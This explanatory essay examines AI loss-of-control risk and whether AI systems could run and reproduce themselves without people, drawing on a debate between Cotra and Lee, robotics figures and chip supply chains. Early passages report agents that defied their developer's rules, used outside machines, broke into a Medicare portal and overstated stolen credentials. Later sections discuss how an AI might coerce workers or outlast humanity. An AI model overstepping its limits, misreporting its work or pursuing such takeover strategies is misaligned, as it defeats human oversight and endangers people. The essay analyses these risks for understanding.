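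Money is another obstacle. A large model needs perhaps eight data-centre chips to run at all. Renting them would cost about $175,000 a year, assuming a rate of $2.50 per chip per hour. Luna's shop has taken in far less than that, even with human staff. An agent might steal money or computing time, and the agents at OpenAI did use other companies' machines, but theft gives the victim a reason to look for the thief.

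The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in February, considers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are getting better at relevant skills, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. The Hugging Face incident came five months later, and OpenAI now calls it a warning shot and evidence that loss of control is a real possibility with today's models. The incident is new evidence that agents can work autonomously, because they kept a shared project going for days against their developer's rules, outside any test of that ability. It is weaker evidence that they can operate independently, because they ran commands on outside machines but their own models stayed on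 OpenAI's computers, where staff could switch them off.

### Breaking and building

The weak links that slow growth may make harm easier. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones points out that production needs every link in a chain to hold, so breaking one is enough to do damage. In the formula for combining tasks, an unlimited supply of one task raises total output only up to a limit, but removing that task reduces output to zero.

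An agent can also be much less reliable when it needs only one success than when it must get every step right. If a project has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it will complete the project 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent that tries 100 separate targets, with only a 1 percent chance of getting into each, will get into at least one 63 percent of the time.

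AI could plausibly do serious harm without people before it could produce much growth without them. An agent wouldn't need to know how to run a port to shut it down. It wouldn't need robots either, since computers already control machinery in ports and power grids. Destructive software also spread by itself long before there were AI agents. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a program that moved from one company's network to the next without anyone steering it. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion.

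That sum is roughly what the world economy produced in an hour. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all its computers and reinstalled 45,000 of them in ten days. The formula assumes that a missing task stays missing, but people find substitutes, restore backups and work late, so losing one task seldom stops the rest for long. A serious attack also usually depends on several steps. The attacker has to get in, find something that matters, do the damage and avoid being stopped in the meantime, and a failure at any step ends the attack. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, whose security Marles compared to a fence rather than a fortress, got in and found aggregate statistics.

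Defenders have less time than they used to. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its first use by attackers had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. If that is even roughly right, repairs that rely on people reading their email the next day will often come too late.

The small harms recorded so far are somewhat reassuring, but the agents responsible were not trying to hurt anyone. They did damage while trying to obtain a statistic or the answer to a test question. An agent that set out to destroy things would choose its targets differently. On the other hand, these agents had advantages that an escaped one would lack, including OpenAI's computers and weeks in which no one was looking for them.

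People were still in charge in the closest thing so far to a test with hostile intent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the next stage. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also sometimes reported stealing credentials that did not work, so its operators had to check its results. Models are considerably better a year later, and the human approvals look like the easiest part of that operation to remove.

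The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can already choose a harmful act and carry it out without human help. Agents have done nothing comparable to produce economic growth, where the best examples are a scheduling rule that engineers installed and a cheaper protein that technicians helped to make. There is almost no evidence about whether an agent could cause large-scale harm, because none has tried. A single destructive act would probably require less than running an economy, since the agent would not need to survive it. Keeping lasting control over people would require much more than a single destructive act. An agent that cut off a country's electricity to get its way would also have to keep its own computers running, and would need someone or something to replace them when they wore out.

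## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

Chips fail, cables corrode and power stations run out of fuel, so AI systems that outlasted people would have to do a great deal of repair and manufacturing. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defined a milestone for this in January 2026. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after everyone suddenly died. The population includes the physical things it depends on, such as chips, factories, power stations and robots.

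### What the machines would have to do

The most urgent job would be keeping the power on. Robots would have to maintain the generators, power lines and buildings that house the chips, and replace whatever wore out. For a while, the AI systems could make extra copies without new hardware by training smaller models to do the same work. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers, and build data centers and power stations for the finished chips. Robots would do the physical work at every step, so the AI systems would also have to make and repair robots.

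The word "indefinitely" makes the definition more demanding. The machines would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra expects this to require science well beyond what people know today. A population of machines that ran for fifty years after humans died out, then stalled for lack of some metal, would not meet the definition.

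Cotra prefers this milestone to artificial general intelligence (AGI) because people can argue endlessly about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition, Cotra disagreed, pointing out that the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine. But she didn't think the argument was worth having, because phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different people. Whether machines could survive a plague that killed all humans leaves less room for interpretation. Many people who think AGI is already here would find her forecast for self-sufficiency absurd, and she wants a milestone that exposes such disagreements.

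The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI system could operate robots well enough to maintain a power grid, but power companies still employed people for the work. If those people died, the system might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra accepts that this system would not be self-sufficient, because she expects little delay in the AI industry between what AI can do and what companies use it for. Her date therefore combines a forecast about technology with one about institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept her forecast about technology and still expect self-sufficiency to come decades later.

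### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra breaks the path to full automation into three thresholds. All of them depend on what would happen to a sector's output if people could no longer work in it:

loss = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people)

So far, removing all the people from any major sector would cut its output by 100 percent. Modern farms would produce far less without combine harvesters, but no combine harvester would plant and tend a crop if all the farm workers vanished. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can first produce something without people, so the loss falls below 100 percent. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

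The table applies this to a country's copper mines, using invented figures in thousands of tonnes a year. The people without AI keep their ordinary machinery.

| Stage | People and AI | AI alone | People alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 10% |
| Adequacy | 120 | 3 | 90 | 97.5% | 25% |
| Parity | 200 | 100 | 90 | 50% | 55% |
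| Beyond parity | 400 | 320 | 90 | 20% | 77.5% |
| Supremacy | 500 | 520 | 90 | −4% | 82% |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100 percent, because people and AI make each other more productive. At parity people are still better at many parts of the job, so the mines would lose half their output without them. Cotra's earlier definition of fully automated AI research allowed a loss of up to 25 percent, so the fourth row would roughly meet that standard. In the last row people only hinder the work, as they now do on a chess team with a computer.

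Nobody would notice when the mines reached adequacy, because testing for it would mean sending everyone home and giving up 117,000 tonnes of copper to learn that the machines could produce 3,000. Cotra thinks AI research may already be in this position. If all the human researchers left, she expects that AI agents would get hopelessly stuck within weeks, but she can't rule out that tens of thousands of them would eventually make some progress. Late in the process, a few people might still do odd jobs along the supply chain while robots did nearly everything else, and it would be unclear whether those people could be replaced.

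She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. Automating AI production, including chips, power and everything behind them, would then mainly require making enough robots and using AI in enough places. Most of the doubts raised by Lee, Narayanan and the weak-link economists concern this last step.

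The measure also needs to specify a period of time. A solar farm would generate about as much electricity the day after everyone died as the day before, so its loss over one day would be close to zero. The loss would reach 100 percent only once parts had had time to fail. Sectors also depend on each other, so mines that run without people will still close if the factory that makes tyres for their trucks needs people to operate.

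If the whole chain did reach adequacy, even very low output might keep some AI systems running. The number of working chips would settle at yearly production multiplied by the number of years a chip lasts. If machines alone could make 100,000 chips a year and each lasted six years, the stock would shrink to 600,000 and stay there. AI systems would survive on those chips, but this would not meet Cotra's definition until production began to grow.

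### An AI that killed everyone too early

An AI system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power stations and make the replacement parts. The research group AI Impacts makes this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Data-centre chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, and replacing them depends on a few specialised firms around the world. Much of these firms' knowledge is only in their engineers' heads, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

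A very capable system might work all of this out for itself. AI Impacts replies that it would be risking its future on untested skills, and that if it tested them first, people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice a hidden motive. But such tests wouldn't have to look suspicious, because chipmakers want to automate their plants and would pay for an AI system to practise in them.

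AI Impacts also considers a system that keeps skilled workers alive, by persuasion or force, until it can do without them. That would require the cooperation of a great many people in many countries. A system with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, though it would have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts doesn't dismiss the possibility, since some people kill others and then themselves.

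A careful AI system that needs people to keep running therefore has a reason to wait before trying to replace them. But this need does not protect people from a system that is reckless, overestimates its abilities, or wants to rule them rather than replace them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI could wipe out both humanity and itself, or dominate a living humanity, without robots, but would need robots to outlive humanity.

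One reader complained that AI Impacts had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's side. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes did try. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses the possibility that a small team could suddenly build a superintelligence that runs on very little computing power. A commenter objected that such a system's robots and solar panels would stop working within weeks or months if modern industry collapsed.

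Byrnes asked the reader to imagine that everyone has died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots can scavenge more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and parts to build more robots. Solar cells last 30 years. Byrnes thinks chips can last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust, and there are hundreds of millions of them to find. Even clumsy robots that students have built for $20,000 can cook a meal when a person controls them. The AI would need a long time to start making chips, but it would have no deadline.

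An AI could also make chips in a simpler way. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which requires machines that are very hard to build. An electron beam can draw finer details with much simpler equipment, but it is so slow that no company would use it for mass production. An AI with no competitors and no deadline could fill square kilometres of warehouse with millions of these machines.

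The reader answered that power grids would collapse within days. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. The reader, who had missed this, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, "albeit painfully and slowly". Earlier in the exchange, the reader had suggested a minimum of 300 to 3,000 years for an AI that took over before automating the economy.

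Byrnes had the better argument about the grid, but plenty of time isn't enough. Each robot must also help to build more than one replacement before it wears out. Suppose a robot works for 300 days, spends half of them on repairs and other chores, and needs 100 days of work to build another robot. It builds 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5 replacements, and the population grows. If it works for only 100 days, it builds half a replacement, and the robots die out within a few generations however clever the AI is. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for robots that rely on scrap. Byrnes also assumes an AI that can match a genius while running on a single chip, whereas today's largest models need several.

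### Robot brains and robot bodies

In 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never arriving.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is the robots' brains, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could suddenly make the existing bodies much more valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades.

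If a person can do a job by remotely controlling a robot but the robot's own software can't, the robot's body is good enough for that job and the software is the limit. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party, apparently with hidden human operators, according to the Understanding AI article *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). The startup Physical Intelligence later trained robots to do 10 of the 15 household tasks on a list by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as turning a sock inside out. For the sock task, its staff first guided a robot through the job successfully 176 times. The trained robots succeeded in 52 percent of their attempts across the tasks, and they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

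This supports Cotra's view, at least for housework, because the same robot bodies did better when a human controlled them. But Holson released a harder list of tasks in January 2026, including hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI reported no known announcement of a solution to any of them.

Touch may be the hardest physical ability to give a robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots will not learn to be dexterous, despite the enormous sums investors are spending to train them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised his reasoning as being that nobody has sensors that can record what a human hand feels, so nobody can collect the right training data. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers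 to make up for weaknesses in their cameras.

Cotra wanted to see a graph of how robot hands were improving. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, by late November 2026 the best robot hands matched or exceeded human hands in dexterity, but not in sensitivity. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch. This indicator has therefore moved in Cotra's direction on dexterity, but much less on touch. Lee himself suggested redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs to work around bad robot hands.

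The AI that controls robots has improved more clearly. OpenAI did not design its Astra model to control machines, but when connected to a robotic arm, it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) reports that, by one measure, language models' ability to act through robots doubles every two months, which would be a 64-fold increase in a year. It is hard to tell from such a measure how much work robots could complete. But Cotra had said that stagnation in general-purpose robotics would make her expect self-sufficiency later, and the field has not stagnated.

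The longest jobs remain difficult for robots. Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember at most 15 minutes of what it has done, while rebuilding an engine takes hours. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, expects general AI companies to supply the long-term planning and robotics firms to teach robots tasks that take five or ten minutes to perform. Planning and performing may be hard to separate, according to Understanding AI, because people often change their plans when they learn something halfway through a job.

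### Robots that last

Lee puts even more weight on repairs. He says nobody will buy a robot to do a job if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory. Repairs would be a bigger problem in a world without people, where another robot would have to replace the motor.

The longest humanoid robot trial with published figures took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over eleven months, a robot called Figure 02 loaded 90,000 metal parts in just over 1,250 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. That is about 26 hours a week and one part every 50 seconds. The robot did the same job throughout, in a space BMW had prepared for it. When a part or its position changes, such robots slow down or stop. Nobody has publicly shown that a humanoid pays for itself on a production line.

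According to *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026), the Chinese company AgiBot put six humanoids in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours in November 2026. Four finished the shift. One could not stock shelves, and another walked out of the store after meeting a full rubbish bin it could not get around. In the same week, two of Xiaomi's robots sorted parts in a factory for eight hours with no reported malfunctions, but the company would not say how many parts they sorted. These results show progress in finishing a shift but provide almost no evidence about how often robots need repairs over several years, which is what Lee wanted to know.

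Prices have changed more, with the average Unitree humanoid falling 72 percent, from about 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. Part of the drop may come from selling smaller models, so the price of a robot that can do factory work has probably fallen less. The American company Agility Robotics has made its robots charge faster and run longer, but their price still holds back sales, according to *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026).

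### How many robots, and what they do

Both debaters said they would watch how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee added that a rapid rise, even if the robots were mediocre, would suggest he was wrong.

That rise has started. Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 were nearly 300 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. About 22,000 were shipped in that period, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), and Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. By the end of September the year's total had passed 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

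Other counts differ a lot. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 over the same months (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Makers also disagree about which robots count as humanoids. Unitree complains that AgiBot includes robots with wheels. The two research firms do agree that shipments almost quadrupled.

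Most of these robots are not replacing workers. According to Counterpoint, 33.6 percent of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, 27 percent to data collection and research, and 19 percent to guiding visitors in public places. Another 12.8 percent went to manufacturing and 4.9 percent to logistics, together about 3,900 robots. Smart Analytics Global reports that more than 70 percent went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but "commercial" could easily include theme parks and shops. In December Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept, though it expects such use to grow in the first half of 2027.

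Humanoid robots in Chinese factories are also only half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. In 2025 China made 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots, most of them fixed machines that each do one job. Lee would see these proportions as support for his view that specialised machines will do most of the work while people carry parts to them and repair them.

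Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Going from 50,000 robots a year in 2026 to 100 million a year takes 11 doublings, so output would reach that level in 2037 if it doubled every year. If it kept quadrupling, it would get there in about 2032. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, or growth of about 79 percent a year from 2026. At that rate, output would reach 100 million a year around 2039. Lee's timetable and Cotra's are therefore both compatible with slower growth than today's. The assumption that good prototypes already exist, so that the 10 to 20 years have begun, is weaker than the assumption about growth. Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the production trend if everyone agreed the robots were as capable as human bodies, and he answered that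 repairs would still be hard to predict.

Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might skip robots like these and build tiny self-copying machines based partly on biology, and she finds it hard to put a very low probability on this. Lee agrees that clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of that knowledge is not in any book.

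Lee's example is a good argument against the idea that robots with human-level hands and minds would be enough, because the survivors in it have both. Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI systems on the work, since automating it is profitable, and that later systems might learn new jobs quickly through reading and trial and error.

Lee doubted that replacing the remaining people in chip factories would be very profitable. He supposed that machines already do most of the routine work, so full automation would save wages without making the factories run much faster. Collier and Cotra replied that the world needs many more chip factories, and that trained staff are scarce wherever companies try to build them. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but thought the main obstacle might be passing on the knowledge rather than doing the physical work. If he is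 right, chipmakers have a strong reason to teach that knowledge to an AI system. Whether they do so before the experts are gone matters more than how long it would take to rediscover everything from textbooks.

### The last one percent

Lee expects that machines will take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and that companies will hire people for the rest, such as crawling under a house to connect a cable, climbing a telephone pole or carrying a box of parts to a machine. Similarly, Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

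Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the number is 30 million and machines take over 99 percent of the work, 300,000 people would still be needed. To get down to 1,000, machines would have to do about 99.997 percent. The work is also spread across many places, which makes the number harder to reduce. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one hour a week, someone still has to be in Chile, and Lee thinks such tasks would require far more than thousands of people.

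Cotra thinks millions of robots could do most of the physical work with only thousands of people filling the gaps, perhaps few enough for an AI system to bribe or coerce. Lee accepts that a weaker milestone, in which an AI runs everything by telling people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do, could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He thinks the AI would need tens of millions of these people and hopes they wouldn't tolerate this.

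### Chip plants, power stations and data centres

Cotra most wants a map of the whole AI supply chain that records what people and machines each do at every step. Such a map could be used to track how many people the AI systems depend on. Until it exists, nobody can tell whether this indicator has changed.

Engineers' knowledge of individual plants mostly fits Lee's account. In a modern chip factory, carriers on ceiling rails take sealed boxes of wafers from one machine to the next, and software routes each box. People install and repair the machines and work out why chips have defects. The leading chipmaker, TSMC, still employs tens of thousands of people, although some of them do research or office work.

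Power stations vary much more in how many people they need on site. Many hydroelectric dams, wind farms and solar farms have nobody there for most of the day, because operators watch them from a control room elsewhere. A large nuclear plant employs several hundred people. Stations that burn coal or gas need a constant supply of fuel. Crews have to repair the power lines after a storm, whichever kind of station feeds them.

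Data centres can go longest without hands-on work. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel tube, sank it off Orkney, Scotland, and left it there for two years. Six servers failed, compared with eight of 135 similar servers on land. AI chips run under heavier loads than those servers did. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. About half were due to faults in the chips or their memory, a rate of roughly one such fault a year for every twelve chips. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant manual work by staff.

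Software can keep a large cluster running by working around broken chips, but it can't replace them, so the number of working chips slowly falls. The servers off Orkney ran for two years without anyone opening the tube, but they used electricity from the local grid, which people maintained.
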